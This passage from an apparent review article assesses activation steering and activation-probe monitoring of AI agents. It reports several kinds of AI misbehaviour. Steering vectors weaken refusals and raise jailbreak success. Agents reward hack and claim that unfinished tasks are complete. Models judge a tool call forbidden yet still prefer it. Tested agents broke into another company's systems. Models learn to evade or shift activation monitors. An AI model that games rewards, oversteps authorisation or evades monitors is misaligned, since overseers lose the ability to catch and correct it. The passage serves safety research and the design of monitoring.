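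To test whether the overlap causes the damage, Li, Fastowski and colleagues subtracted each vector's component along the refusal direction, r, and steered again. If the overlap were the only cause, the effect on attack success should have disappeared. In the five larger models, it shrank by only about 15 to 25 per cent on average. They suggest that refusal depends on more than one direction, or that later layers rebuild what the subtraction removed. Either way, a developer cannot make a vector safe just by subtracting the refusal direction.

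*Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (Ong, Sim and colleagues, 2026) questions whether overlap is even a useful warning. The researchers steered about 50 behaviours in each of three models and had a separate language model score the answers on 67 behaviours. A steering vector's similarity to the refusal direction did not predict its effect on refusal. Some pairs of behaviours also had opposite effects on each other. For example, steering one model towards thoroughness made it disclose uncertainty more often, but steering it towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. No measure of similarity between two vectors can predict such opposite effects, because the similarity is the same in both directions.

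The two studies probably conflict less than they seem to. Ong and colleagues scored refusal on ordinary and borderline prompts and did not attack the models, while Li, Fastowski and colleagues found a relation that was steepest under attack. The studies also used different traits and built their vectors differently. A developer could reasonably worry about a vector that overlaps strongly with refusal, but should not assume that a vector is safe without such overlap.

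### Effects beyond refusal

Steering can change behaviours other than refusal. Ong and colleagues found that steering one behaviour significantly changed another in 33 to 50 per cent of the pairs tested. The median significant change was 0.20 to 0.25 points, mostly on a four-point scale. About 64 per cent of the variation came from a single trade-off between elaborate and terse answers, so many of these side effects are changes of style. Such changes do not necessarily remove a safeguard, although an agent that explains itself less may be harder to supervise.

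*SteeringSafety*, the benchmark by Siu and colleagues, looks more directly at safety. It covers 17 datasets grouped into seven areas, including harmfulness, bias, reasoning and social behaviour. The researchers steered three small models to answer harmful requests, to hallucinate less or to show less bias, and measured what happened in the areas they had not targeted. Their measure of entanglement is

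entanglement = √(average of (steered score − unsteered score)²)

where the average runs over all the datasets outside the target area. Squaring means that an improvement counts as much as a loss, so high entanglement shows that steering is imprecise but not that it is harmful.

Social behaviours, such as flattering users or prolonging conversations, changed most, along with moral and political judgments. Average entanglement in the worst-affected area was above 10 per cent in Llama 3.1 8B and around 5 per cent in the other two models. Reasoning hardly changed, with entanglement below 2 per cent. Some changes had no consistent direction. For example, steering against hallucination moved Gemma's political answers to the left and Llama's to the right. Removing refusals made two models less likely to quietly alter a user's opinion when rewording it, which is an improvement.

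All of these side effects could arise by accident, but anyone who can write to a model's activations can also manipulate it in ways that prompt filters do not detect. *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering* (2026), which proposes a less disruptive way to steer, recommends access controls for this reason. In *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment*, Cao, Lou and colleagues (2026) found that a vector built from one narrow kind of unsafe training data made Qwen3.5-27B give harmful answers in all 16 categories they tested. The unsteered model almost never gave harmful answers. Because the training data were unsafe, the result supports controlling who can steer a model, but it is not evidence against vectors built from harmless data.

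### Vectors that make a model safer

Supporters of steering can reply that overlap with refusal can also make a model more resistant to attack, and Li, Fastowski and colleagues did find vectors that lowered attack success. But the vector for opposing LGBTQ rights, which points partly along the refusal direction, sharply increased refusals of harmless requests in the Qwen models, and developers are unlikely to choose that trait anyway.

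A more useful approach is to build safety into the vector. Xiong and colleagues tried this on Llama 3 by mixing 50 harmless instructions paired with compliant openings and 50 harmful ones paired with refusals. Plain harmful requests succeeded 5 per cent of the time, compared with 36 per cent with the ordinary compliance vector and 4 per cent without steering. Under adaptive attack, the rates were 76, 93 and 73 per cent. The model still refused only 1 per cent of harmless requests, down from 2. This nearly removes the side effect, at least in one model on one benchmark. However, the model already refused so few harmless requests that the test is weak evidence of whether the mixed vector would keep the benefit of compliance steering elsewhere. Gemma, which refused 18 per cent, would have been a better test.

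Steering can also serve as the safeguard itself, by adding a refusal vector. In *PatchBench*, Canesse, Le Bail and colleagues (2026) tested this on requests that each model was known to answer harmfully. For each request, they generated 19 harmful variants and 10 harmless prompts that shared the request's structure or alarming words. The table compares an always-on refusal vector with the conditional version from Lee and colleagues.

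| Model | Harmful refused, unsteered (%) | Harmful refused, always on (%) | Harmful refused, conditional (%) | Harmless answered, unsteered (%) | Harmless answered, always on (%) | Harmless answered, conditional (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 40.1 | 95.6 | 82.5 | 98.6 | 66.8 | 82.4 |
| Mistral 7B | 32.2 | 89.9 | 67.5 | 99.2 | 63.2 | 91.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 31.2 | 88.4 | 81.5 | 97.1 | 47.8 | 70.8 |
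| Gemma 3 4B | 18.2 | 87.1 | 58.5 | 98.8 | 28.4 | 76.8 |

With the vector always on, Gemma answered barely a quarter of the harmless prompts. These prompts were deliberately similar to harmful ones, so a typical user would see far fewer wrong refusals. But some agents, such as one that reviews code for security holes, would constantly get prompts like these.

### Steering only when needed

Conditional steering is the most natural reply to the critics, since a vector that is switched off cannot weaken anything. The two studies with the most striking results, by Xiong and colleagues and by Li, Fastowski and colleagues, did not examine it. Both applied their vectors to every request, so their figures are little evidence about a system that steers rarely. Conditional steering would also help some purposes more than others. For example, a developer who wants JSON in every answer has to steer every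 answer, including the answers to harmful requests.

Canesse and colleagues tested conditional steering, and the table shows that all four models still answered many harmless prompts under it. However, they also refused fewer harmful ones, and Llama still refused 29 per cent of the harmless prompts. AlphaSteer, a method that learns edits designed to leave harmless inputs alone, did better on Qwen, which refused 92.5 per cent of the harmful prompts and answered 94.2 per cent of the harmless ones. But it lowered Qwen's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, by about 5 points, and Mistral's and Gemma's scores by about 10.

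Siu and colleagues found that conditional steering usually improved the trade-off between the intended effect and side effects. When they steered towards harmful answers, it had as much of the intended effect as unrestricted steering, with fewer changes elsewhere. It worked poorly for bias, probably because questions about bias resemble the ordinary prompts used to set the threshold, so steering was applied too often. In one case, conditional steering still did serious damage. When it was used to stop Llama 3.1 8B from contradicting the text it was given, the model started to answer some harmful requests and became more openly biased.

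None of these studies tested activation capping, so they do not show that it weakens a model's refusals. Their results are a reason to test whether it does.

### Testing before release

Xiong and colleagues recommend that developers attack their own steered models before release, and again whenever they change the vector, the layers or the strength. Their experiments suggest that such tests would reveal the damage, since they found it with a public benchmark and existing attack software that a company could also have used.

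A developer who checks only whether steering has made a model less capable will miss failures to answer harmless prompts and changes in how often attacks succeed. In experiments by Canesse and colleagues, conditional steering lowered Llama's MMLU score by only 0.07 points, while the share of harmless prompts it answered fell by 26 points. Li, Fastowski and colleagues likewise found that general knowledge scores mostly changed by less than 5 points, even where attack success changed by far more.

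Measuring everything is expensive. Ong and colleagues needed about 128,000 steered answers per model to fill in their table of effects. They therefore tried to forecast side effects without steering at all, using at most about 2,000 ordinary answers per model. From these they learned a matrix W that estimates how a change at one layer will look a few layers later, and a probe p for each behaviour. The forecast for a vector v is then

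predicted effect = (Wv) · p

A positive number means that steering should strengthen the behaviour, and a negative number means that it should weaken it. For the tenth of effects that the method predicted to be largest, it got the direction right 68 to 78 per cent of the time, compared with 50 to 58 per cent for always guessing the more common direction. The method was worse at predicting size, and knowing which behaviours tend to change under any steering was a better guide. A developer could use such forecasts to decide what to test first, but the forecasts are wrong too often to replace the tests.

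None of the studies steered a model through a long task with tools, which is the setting that matters most for agents. Xiong and colleagues measured whether a steered model would write something harmful when asked. A company deploying an agent would also need to know whether steering makes the agent more likely to obey a malicious instruction in a web page, or to abandon a legitimate task halfway through.

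## The case for reading internal states without changing them

Steering can weaken an agent's refusals because it alters the computation that produces them. A monitor only reads the activations, so the agent behaves as it would without one unless the operator responds to a high score by flagging the task, pausing it or blocking the next tool call.

A monitor's mistakes are also easier to notice than a steering vector's. If a monitor raises too many false alarms, it stops legitimate work and users complain, whereas a steering vector's bad side effect may go unnoticed until someone attacks the model. Harmful behaviour that a monitor misses does go unnoticed, but the agent is no more dangerous than it would be without the monitor, unless people have relaxed other controls because of it.

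OpenAI takes this approach with its own agents. In July 2026, agents it was testing in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. A month later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) described a monitoring system that starts with probes on every token the model generates. Suspicious activity goes to slower automated investigators, which examine the agent's tool calls, its available reasoning and the sequence of events. The most serious alerts page the safety, security and research teams, which OpenAI expects to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm was false.

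### Probes for reward hacking

Reward hacking means satisfying the measure of success without doing the intended task, for instance by stealing the answer key to a test. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) reports an internal signal that accompanies reward hacking. Goodfire sells interpretability tools, so it has a commercial interest in the result.

Goodfire ran three open models (Kimi K3, GLM 5.2 and Qwen 3.8 Max) on three common agent benchmarks and found reward hacking in 50 to 96 per cent of runs. Its examples of reward hacking are recognising that the task is an evaluation, reasoning about hidden tests, and copying a solution from memory despite an instruction to work it out. Only the last is plainly cheating, since an agent that reasons about hidden tests may still do honest work. A stricter definition would probably give lower rates.

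Goodfire found the signal by applying difference-in-means to simple synthetic code examples, then looked for the internet text that most strongly activated the resulting direction. One passage was about manufacturers who design computers to do well on speed tests, and another was about an image-translation program that cheated by hiding information in its output. This is good evidence that the direction represents gaming a measure in general, not a quirk of the code examples. But both passages describe cheating by someone else, so an agent that checks a benchmark for loopholes might strongly activate the direction while doing nothing wrong.

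Goodfire says its probes caught cases that a language model reading the agents' written reasoning had missed, and that they worked well beyond their training data. Such claims should be reported with a false-alarm rate, especially when the behaviour is this common. If 96 per cent of runs involve reward hacking, a detector that flags every run is right 96 per cent of the time.

Goodfire suggests using the probes to pause runs and to find faulty tests that encourage cheating. Neither use rewards a model for lowering its probe score, which matters because models trained against activation monitors can learn to evade them. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026) lists robustness to deliberate evasion as an open question, particularly when developers optimise against probe scores.

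### Suspicious states that don't lead to cheating

A high reward-hacking score doesn't necessarily mean that an agent is about to cheat. In *From Reward-Hack Activations to Agentic Risk States*, Wilhelm and Kao (2026) fine-tuned versions of a Qwen model on harmless data, examples of reward hacking, or mixtures of the two. The agents then played ALFWorld, a text game about household tasks. The researchers had added ways to cheat, such as choosing an easy grader or claiming that an unfinished task was complete. A monitor scored each step for reward hacking on a scale from 0 to 1.

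| Training data | Average monitor score | Steps on which the agent cheated (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless only | 0.50 | 0.1 |
| Weakest mixture | 0.82 | 0.3 |
| Middle mixture | 0.28 | 2.5 |
| Strongest mixture | 0.89 | 22.5 |
| Reward hacking only | 0.97 | 1.0 |

The paper's headline exploit rate for the strongest mixture is 45 per cent, but that figure seems to count each exploit twice. Only the lower rates in the table match the paper's total of 184 exploits in 7,322 steps.

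The version trained only on reward hacking had the highest score but seldom cheated, while the middle mixture had the lowest score and cheated more often. Wilhelm and Kao interpret the score as a sign of a latent tendency that leads to cheating only when circumstances allow it. But all five versions played the same game, so opportunity can't be the whole explanation.

Using activations alone to flag the fifth of steps that looked riskiest, the monitor caught 68 per cent of the steps that came just before an exploit. Exploits are rare, so only about one flagged step in twelve led to one. At the same flagging rate, the monitor caught 20 per cent of a broader category of bad actions, which included invalid and counterproductive moves. This was no better than choosing steps at random. Adding the model's uncertainty about its next token and facts about the situation, such as the previous action,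 raised that share to 31 per cent but lowered the share for exploits to 60 per cent. The paper's case for including context is therefore much stronger for bad actions in general than for exploits.

Wilhelm and Kao also tried subtracting the reward-hacking direction from the agent's activations. With the subtraction always on, the score agents earned without really completing the task fell by 0.8 points for the weakest mixture, 2.0 for the middle one and 2.2 for the strongest. The middle and strongest mixtures also chose the easy grader less often and made fewer false claims of completion. Subtracting only when the monitor score crossed a threshold worked less consistently.

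The researchers planned to compare task success too, but they report no success figures for the steered agents, so the agents may have cheated less partly because they did less of everything. Wilhelm and Kao call the subtraction an "intervention probe" rather than a mitigation. It shows that the direction has some influence on cheating, but it helped only in selected versions of one model. They think a deployed system would need to adapt the steering to the context.

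### Judging a whole trajectory

Some actions are harmful only in the context of what came before. *Agent Safety from Within* (Jiao and Anderson, 2026) gives the example of an agent that pays an invoice when the user authorised only a review. The vendor and the amount are correct, and no single message looks harmful. To recognise the harm, one has to judge the trajectory, the full record of what the agent read, wrote and did.

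The TACIT detector feeds an agent's trajectory to a separate, unmodified model and applies a probe to that model's activations, not the agent's. A company could therefore use TACIT on an agent whose activations it cannot access.

Jiao and Anderson first tested guard models, which are language models trained to label content as safe or unsafe. They used pairs of trajectories with identical messages and final actions, which differed only in that one lacked some information in the description of the tool the agent called. The guards' own output scores ranked the unsafe trajectory higher no more often than chance, but a direction in the same guards' activations ranked up to 94 per cent of pairs correctly. When the researchers made the same change to a tool that the agent never called, the direction did no better than chance, as it should. The direction for unsafe tool use was also almost at right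 angles to the direction for openly harmful content, so a probe trained on one may miss the other.

They then trained TACIT on six collections of labelled trajectories. The table gives macro-F1, a score out of 100 that penalises both missed harm and false alarms and gives the safe and unsafe classes equal weight. The second column gives the score on each collection when TACIT's training included no examples from it.

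| Detector | Familiar collections | Unfamiliar collections |
|---|---|---|
| Best open guard model | 62.3 | 61.1 |
| TACIT, one linear probe | 80.7 | 62.6 |
| TACIT, several layers combined | 86.2 | 65.7 |

Most of TACIT's lead disappears on unfamiliar collections. With Llama 3.1 8B as the reading model, the single probe scored 58.3, below the guard. TACIT's large advantage in the first column therefore probably comes mainly from training on similar data. A full fine-tune of the same Qwen model on the same data scored about 84, between the two versions of TACIT, which supports this explanation. However, the single probe has only 5,121 trainable parameters, took a sixth as long to train as the full fine-tune, and gives a verdict in 40 milliseconds.

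The detector classified finished trajectories. To prevent harm, an operator would have to run it after each step, while the trajectory is still incomplete.

A model computes its activations from its input, so they cannot contain anything about the agent's behaviour that is absent from the full input. Gao (2026) states formally in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* that a perfect reader of the text would do at least as well as any probe. The advantage of a probe is practical. Kramár and colleagues cite earlier work in which probes often detected high-stakes or deceptive behaviour sooner and more efficiently than text classifiers. Gao's results are mixed. With thresholds set to limit false alarms to 5 per cent, adding activations to a text-based monitor raised detection from 38 to 64 per cent for high-stakes requests, and from 61 to 72 per cent for predicting refusals. It brought no improvement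 in a test of whether agents would obey planted instructions.

### False alarms over a long task

If a monitor wrongly fires on a share p of harmless steps, and the steps are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in n steps is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

At a rate of 1 per cent over 200 steps, this gives the 87 per cent mentioned earlier, and a harmless task would set off two alarms on average.

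How much an operator can learn from an alarm also depends on how rare real misconduct is. Suppose an operator runs 10,000 tasks of 200 steps each, ten of the tasks involve a harmful action, and the monitor catches nine of those ten.

| False alarms per harmless step (%) | Harmless tasks flagged (%) | Harmless tasks flagged (number) | Flagged tasks that are harmful (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 87 | about 8,650 | 0.1 |
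| 0.1 | 18 | about 1,810 | 0.5 |
| 0.01 | 2 | about 200 | 4 |
| 0.005 | 1 | about 100 | 8 |

In the first row, nearly every task gets flagged, so a flagged task is no more likely to be harmful than one picked at random. To interrupt only 1 per cent of harmless tasks, the operator needs an error rate of about one step in 20,000. The table also overstates how well stricter thresholds work, because they would normally miss more of the harmful tasks.

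Steps in a real task are not independent. A security review may trigger the monitor again and again, while an agent that books flights never does. Without assuming independence, Gao shows only that the rate per task lies between p and np (or 100 per cent, if np is larger). For 1 per cent and 200 steps, that means anywhere from 1 to 100 per cent. Operators therefore have to measure false alarms on whole tasks. By Gao's formula, an operator who wants to be 95 per cent confident that at most a share α of harmless tasks will set off an alarm needs at least

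ln(0.05) / ln(1 − α)

independent harmless tasks to set the threshold. This comes to 59 tasks for a limit of 5 per cent and 299 for a limit of 1 per cent. With only the minimum number, the threshold has to equal the highest score that any of those tasks produced, which may be too high to catch much.

Gao's test on planted instructions shows that a probe can rank runs well and still miss every harmful case. One probe had an AUROC of 0.92, meaning that a randomly chosen harmful run scored higher than a randomly chosen harmless one 92 per cent of the time. With a threshold meant to limit false alarms to 5 per cent, it caught none of the 38 cases in which the agent obeyed the planted instruction at least once in ten attempts. That is a very poor result, although Gao had set 40 harmful cases as the minimum for a firm conclusion. Other monitors in the same test had thresholds meant to produce 10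 per cent false alarms but produced 19 to 20 per cent.

The usual remedy is to use a probe that needs little compute only to decide which tasks get a closer look. In the second row of the table, if a slower reviewer dismissed 99 per cent of the wrongly flagged tasks and upheld the nine correct ones, about 18 false alarms would remain beside nine real ones, few enough for people to check. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes a similar defence against jailbreaks, in which lightweight classifiers screen all the traffic and pass only suspicious exchanges to classifiers that use more compute. The system includes linear probes. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists five stages: activation probes, a model-based reviewer, an investigative agent, an automated investigation and a human response.

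The first stage takes very little computation. Anthropic found that a method adding about one layer's worth slightly outperformed a separate classifier that added 25 per cent. The later stages take more, and OpenAI puts the overhead of its whole system at roughly 20 per cent of the computation it monitors.

False alarms still affect users. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced a monitor that checks the reasoning and actions of Astra, a model with advanced hacking abilities, and automatically stops activity that may be unauthorised. OpenAI warned that the monitor might also interrupt legitimate work, including long-running agent tasks. Users of ChatGPT or Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, may get a chance to review the action and continue, but for customers who use the model through the programming interface, the task stops.

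### Judgements that don't control actions

The main argument for changing internal states as well as reading them is that a model can recognise an action as wrong and still prefer it. In *Says BLOCK, Still Acts*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave three open models of 24 to 32 billion parameters simulated office tasks in which a particular tool call was possible but against policy. They asked each model either to judge the call, answering ALLOW or BLOCK, or to choose its next action. Qwen judged that the call should be blocked but still preferred to make it in 16 of the 60 test scenarios, Mistral in 35 and Gemma in all 60.

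The models still had the relevant information when they chose. A probe trained on activations from the judging task could also distinguish permitted calls from forbidden ones in activations from the choosing task, with an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.88. The probe's threshold transferred less well. In a separate check on Qwen, a probe ranked every case correctly but classified them no better than chance until the researchers reset its threshold.

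Chen and colleagues then computed one direction that pushes a model's judgement towards BLOCK and another that pushes its choice of action away from the forbidden call. At equal strength, the judgement direction changed the choice only 1.0 to 3.6 per cent as much as the action direction did. The researchers also had the models write BLOCK before choosing an action. Pushing the activations behind that verdict further towards BLOCK affected the later choice no more than a random push did.

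The study measured how strongly the models preferred each call, not what they did over a whole task. But if the result holds in deployed agents, developers cannot assume that an agent that is better at recognising unsafe actions will take fewer of them. Supporters of steering can argue that it has to target whatever controls the choice, and the action direction does control it to some extent. Steering along a direction found by asking the model for safety judgements may achieve very little.

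The finding is a weaker objection to monitors that can stop a tool call. Software outside the model blocks the call, so the block works whether or not the model's judgement influences the agent's choice. The judgement is still readable when the agent chooses, so the software can even enforce it. But blocking leaves the task unfinished, and it does little against harm that builds up over many steps, each of which looks acceptable.

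An operator can also influence the agent's choice without editing activations. When Chen and colleagues put a BLOCK verdict into the prompt as text, all three models' preferences shifted strongly. An operator could therefore turn a probe's reading into a written warning, or give the agent access to the probe. Steering the agent as well might make the probe less reliable, because editing the activations can remove information the probe needs.

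## The case for letting an agent consult and adjust its own states

Chen and colleagues found in simulated office tasks that a model can internally represent a tool call as forbidden and still favor making it. A written verdict in the prompt did change that preference, which is a reason to give agents a readable version of their own internal states. *PaaT* (Probe as a Tool), an ICML 2026 workshop paper, argues that agents lack proprioception, the sense by which people know where their limbs are without looking. Agents can't read their own activations, so growing uncertainty or a loop in their reasoning stays hidden until it leads to a harmful action.

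The main advantage of giving an agent access to such signals is in how it can respond to them. An outside monitor can flag a task, pause it or block a call. An agent has the details of the task in its context, so it could reopen a file it was unsure about, ask the user a question or drop a plan that keeps failing, and then carry on. It could plausibly also correct itself earlier than an outside system that waits for it to act. But a monitor with a probe has its score as soon as the model computes the activations, while an agent has to write a tool call before it sees the signal.

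### How good the reading has to be

Suppose an agent makes a mistake on a share e of its steps, and a reading of its own uncertainty lets it fix a share c of those mistakes. The reading also raises a false alarm on a share f of the correct steps, and in a share d of those cases the agent changes a correct step into a wrong one. Its error rate per step is then

e(1 − c) + (1 − e)fd

With an error rate e of 1 per cent per step and no reading of its internal states, the agent completes 200 independent steps without an error 13 per cent of the time. If a reading lets it fix half its mistakes and never raises a false alarm, this rises to 37 per cent. If the reading also raises a false alarm on 1 per cent of correct steps, and the agent spoils half of those, the figure falls to 14 per cent. False alarms can therefore do direct damage when the agent acts on them alone, whereas an outside monitor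 would pass them to a person.

Researchers know little about how accurate such readings are in agents. The survey *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) found one preprint that uses probes to abandon agent runs that are likely to fail, but no work on whether a probe trained on question answering still measures uncertainty when the model acts as an agent. It may not, because part of an agent's uncertainty comes from its tools and surroundings. A model whose confidence is well judged on history questions may still misjudge whether a website has changed since yesterday.

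*Agentic Control in Variational Language Models* (2026) demonstrates on a small scale that internal uncertainty can guide action. It describes a language model with some randomness built into its hidden computation, and a controller that uses the resulting uncertainty to choose the system's next action. However, the controller is built on top of the model, so the model never has to decide whether to consult that uncertainty.

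### Who decides when the agent sees the reading

That decision is the main subject of *PaaT*. Its agents can call functions during a task to get probe readings of their own confidence and likelihood of refusing. The paper compares this with other ways of using the same probes, ranging from system-controlled to agent-controlled. System-side enforcement means that software acts on the reading whatever the agent does. Passive injection means that software automatically puts the reading into the agent's context. Agent-callable access means that the agent sees the reading only if it requests it.

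On AgentHarm, a benchmark that measures how readily agents use tools to carry out harmful tasks, agents that could request the reading complied less often. Injecting the same signal without a request could make them comply more often. System-side enforcement more than halved compliance among small models, whose safety training is weakest.

It isn't obvious why an unrequested reading should do harm. The number may be ambiguous. A low likelihood of refusal is meant to warn that the agent's safeguards are failing, but the agent could take it as a hint that the request is acceptable. Chen and colleagues inserted the word BLOCK, which is much less ambiguous, and this may be why their inserted text helped. Requesting a reading might also help regardless of its content, because an agent that stops to check has already interrupted the harmful task. Comparing the probe with a dummy function that returns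 random scores would show how much of the benefit comes from the probe.

*Feedback That Backfires* (2026) describes a similar problem in small agents, which sometimes repeat a tool call that has just failed. It measures the effect of recording the failure in the agent's context as

G = log(probability of the failed call before the record) − log(probability of the same call after it)

A useful record makes the failed call less likely, so G is positive. If the probability instead rises from 20 to 30 per cent, G is −0.41, and the feedback has backfired. The record marks the call as a failure, but it also gives the model the text of the call to copy, and the tendency to copy can outweigh the failure label. A safety score contains no harmful call to copy, so this explanation probably doesn't apply to passive injection. Still, both results show that an agent can behave worse when given more information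 about its own failings.

The enforcement result supports the case for outside monitors. Small models most need protection and may also be the worst at using probe readings sensibly, so their operators have good reason to let software act on those readings.

### Models with their own steering controls

An agent that can read its states might also be allowed to change them. *Machinic Psychopharmacology* (Black and Bloom, 2026), from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), tested this on two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B. It was a hackathon project, done mostly in two to three days with code largely written by AI. The results are therefore preliminary and can't settle how a frontier agent would use self-steering.

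The researchers built 40 steering vectors for states such as calm, focused, melancholic and dissociated, and for real and fictional drugs. They computed each one by difference-in-means, comparing about 150 short stories told by a narrator in that state with stories told by a neutral narrator. The models could call one tool to apply a vector at a chosen dose and another to clear all effects. In some runs the prompt described the vectors as drugs, and in others as cognitive aids or simply as vectors.

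In the first setting, the models had no task and were free to explore. Early on, they often steered themselves so strongly that they could no longer write the call that would clear the effects, and they got stuck in repetitive and sometimes distressing loops. The researchers added a monitor, which they named the "trip sitter". The first time a model's text broke down, the monitor removed all steering, and the second time it ended the run. Any self-steering tool needs an off switch that works without the agent, because steering can damage the agent's ability to turn it off.

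The free exploration included placebo runs, in which the tool reported success but applied nothing. The models often acted intoxicated anyway. A vector's name is a kind of prompt, so an agent's account of how steering affected it is poor evidence unless someone has run the same test with the steering secretly off. Both models most often chose "creative", "focused" and "curious". Qwen3-8B picked negative states such as melancholic about three times as often under real steering as under placebo, a difference too large to be chance, while Qwen3-32B showed no clear difference. The researchers don't know why the smaller model did this, but suggest it may have been testing whether opposite vectors cancel out.

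In some runs, the models then worked on ordinary school mathematics problems. In others, designed to be frustrating, the user rejected every answer for five rounds, whether or not it was right.

| Situation | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary mathematics, self-steering optional | Never self-steered | Never self-steered |
| Ordinary mathematics, self-steering compulsory | Accuracy fell by up to 42 points | Accuracy hardly changed |
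| Every answer rejected, neutral or aggressive user | Self-steered in about 10% of runs | Under 10% of runs |
| Every answer rejected, sarcastic user | Self-steered in up to 68% of runs | Under 10% of runs |

Steering was optional in about 1,000 runs, so the models' tendency not to use it is well established for this task. When they had to steer, they mostly chose "focused" or "creative", which sound useful for mathematics, but their performance did not improve. The results do not support the idea that these models can improve their work by adjusting their own states.

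Under frustration, Qwen3-8B's second most common choice was "dumbed_down", which it never picked during free exploration. UK AISI suggests that the vector may have served as an off switch under pressure. But the menu in these runs was much shorter and consisted mostly of productivity vectors, so "dumbed_down" had fewer alternatives. The effect of sarcasm is more worrying for deployment, because a user could make the model several times more likely to alter its own activations just by changing their tone. A hostile user or web page might do so on purpose.

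Larger models may do better. UK AISI credits Sauers and colleagues with an earlier experiment in which Kimi K2, a far larger open model, could adjust one of its own sparse-autoencoder features through a tool. The researchers asked Kimi to rate how it felt while steered and at baseline, so the experiment doesn't show whether self-steering helps a model do its work.

### Shifting activations without a tool

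If models could already control their activations unaided, a steering tool would add little, and activation monitors would be unreliable because a model could evade them. Researchers have tested for this ability using methods borrowed from neurofeedback, in which people see a live measure of their brain activity and learn to change it.

*Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control* (2025) first reported such control in language models. It gave models sentences with labels computed from their own activations, then asked for a new sentence with a given label, and the models succeeded. Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Neurofeedback*, object that the models could have done this from the text alone. If sentences about helping people have the label 1, a model can write another without any access to its activations.

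Aoki and colleagues therefore had four models repeat one fixed sentence for 50 turns while trying to maximise a score. The models didn't know that the score came from a probe on their activations. For example, if the probe gave the sentence a probability p of being positive, some sessions rewarded 100p and others rewarded 100 − 100p. A model with real control should raise p in the first kind of session and lower it in the second. The researchers compared the two kinds of session across three datasets and five layers, using both the probe's output and the model's own judgement of the sentence. The expected difference was statistically significant in 45 of 120 comparisons, but these clustered in one dataset and one model.

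Every effect was smaller than half a standard deviation. An effect of that size isn't negligible for a monitor with a sharp threshold, but each effect measures the gap between two opposite goals, so a model trying only to lower its score would probably change it less. The paper concludes that current models may be less able to hide information from oversight than the 2025 result implied.

Baldelli, Kozierok and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Model In-Context Neurofeedback Reveals (Limited) Activation Control in LLMs*, separated the two explanations more directly. A writer model produced sentences, which were scored from the activations of a subject model as it processed them. If access to its own activations helped, a model should have moved its own score further than an equally skilled outside writer could. Gemma-4-31B moved its own scores by 24 points on a 100-point scale and Qwen3.5-27B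 by 11, but they moved other models' scores by similar amounts, so they had learned which sentences score well.

With the sentence fixed, the researchers measured control as

control = (change in score when told to raise it) − (change in score when told to lower it)

where each change is relative to sessions that displayed random scores. After 30 turns, control was greatest in Qwen3.5-27B, at 1.8 points. Qwen3.6-27B reached 1.1 points and Gemma-4-31B only 0.4. The other seven models stayed within 0.2 points of zero. The researchers then used sentences that safety monitors flag, such as false statements for a truthfulness monitor, and asked eight models to change the monitor's score. No model learned to lower it, and letting the models reason first didn't help. Baldelli and colleagues conclude that this kind of control might not yet threaten activation monitors, but that researchers should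 track it as models improve.

*Measuring Activation Control in Large Language Models* (Kowalski, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues, 2026) reports a less reassuring result from tests of 25 open models. Each model was told to copy a sentence while thinking, or not thinking, about an unrelated word, a task taken from *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026). Most models could strengthen the named concept in their activations, and many could control by how much. When told not to think about it, they usually kept it too weak for probes to detect. The paper recommends that AI companies measure this ability in future models.

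The two findings are compatible. Copying a sentence about a crowded bus doesn't require thinking about bread, so a model that keeps bread out of its activations leaves them roughly as they would have been anyway. A deceptive agent would have to hide something it was using. The monitor test by Baldelli and colleagues is closer to that case, because the flagged content was in the sentence itself, and the models failed the test.

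The experiment with free writing is more relevant to an agent that can call a probe, because such an agent chooses its own words and gets the same kind of feedback as the models in these studies. It could reword a harmful plan until the probe's reading looked safe, even without special access to its activations. An operator can reduce this risk by using one probe for the agent to consult and a separate one for stopping it.

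In the same experiments, the monitors' scores for a fixed sentence drifted by tens of points over a session, whether the feedback was real or random. An agent that consulted such a probe late in a long task could get a very different reading than it would have at the start, even if nothing was wrong at either point.

### Testing and recording an agent that steers itself

A developer can test a fixed steering vector before release, but an agent that picks its own vectors may put itself into a state that nobody has tested. If an agent could use at most two of the 40 vectors from the hackathon at once, each at one of three strengths, it would have 7,141 possible settings, including no steering. Ong and colleagues used roughly 2,500 answers for each behaviour they steered, and at that rate a full test would need about 18 million answers.

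The true number is higher, because the order of events matters too. In the UK AISI setup, clearing a vector stops it from affecting new tokens, but the model can still draw on the steered activations of earlier tokens. The researchers found that models could identify a vector somewhat better than chance from those earlier activations alone. Two agents with the same settings at step 50 can therefore be in different states if one steered itself at step 10. To undo that, the operator would have to recompute the whole context without steering.

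Supporters can reply that self-steering leaves better evidence than steering that software applies in the background. An agent that steers itself has to write a tool call with the name of the vector and the dose, and the call goes into the log with the agent's other actions. An investigator could match each change of state with the actions that followed.

A log of the agent's steering requests is an advantage over hidden steering, but it helps only after the event. It also records what the agent requested, which may differ from what the software applied. In the placebo runs, an extreme case, the transcripts contain steering calls that did nothing. A useful record would also need the vector's exact values, the layers edited, and the tokens at which the edit began and ended.

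Limiting the tool is a better answer to the objection. If an agent may use only one of five vectors at a time, each at a single tested strength and for a set number of tokens, testing all six settings, including no steering, would take about 15,000 answers. Interactions over time would still need separate checks. But the agent would then decide little more than when to steer, and the operator would have to show that the agent chooses better moments than a threshold on a probe would.

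An operator can also let an agent read its internal states without letting it steer them. The agent receives a probe's reading as a line of text, its activations stay unedited, and the log contains everything it saw. The evidence from *PaaT* that agents behave more safely with access to their own states is about this read-only access.

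## Whether a steering direction does what its label says

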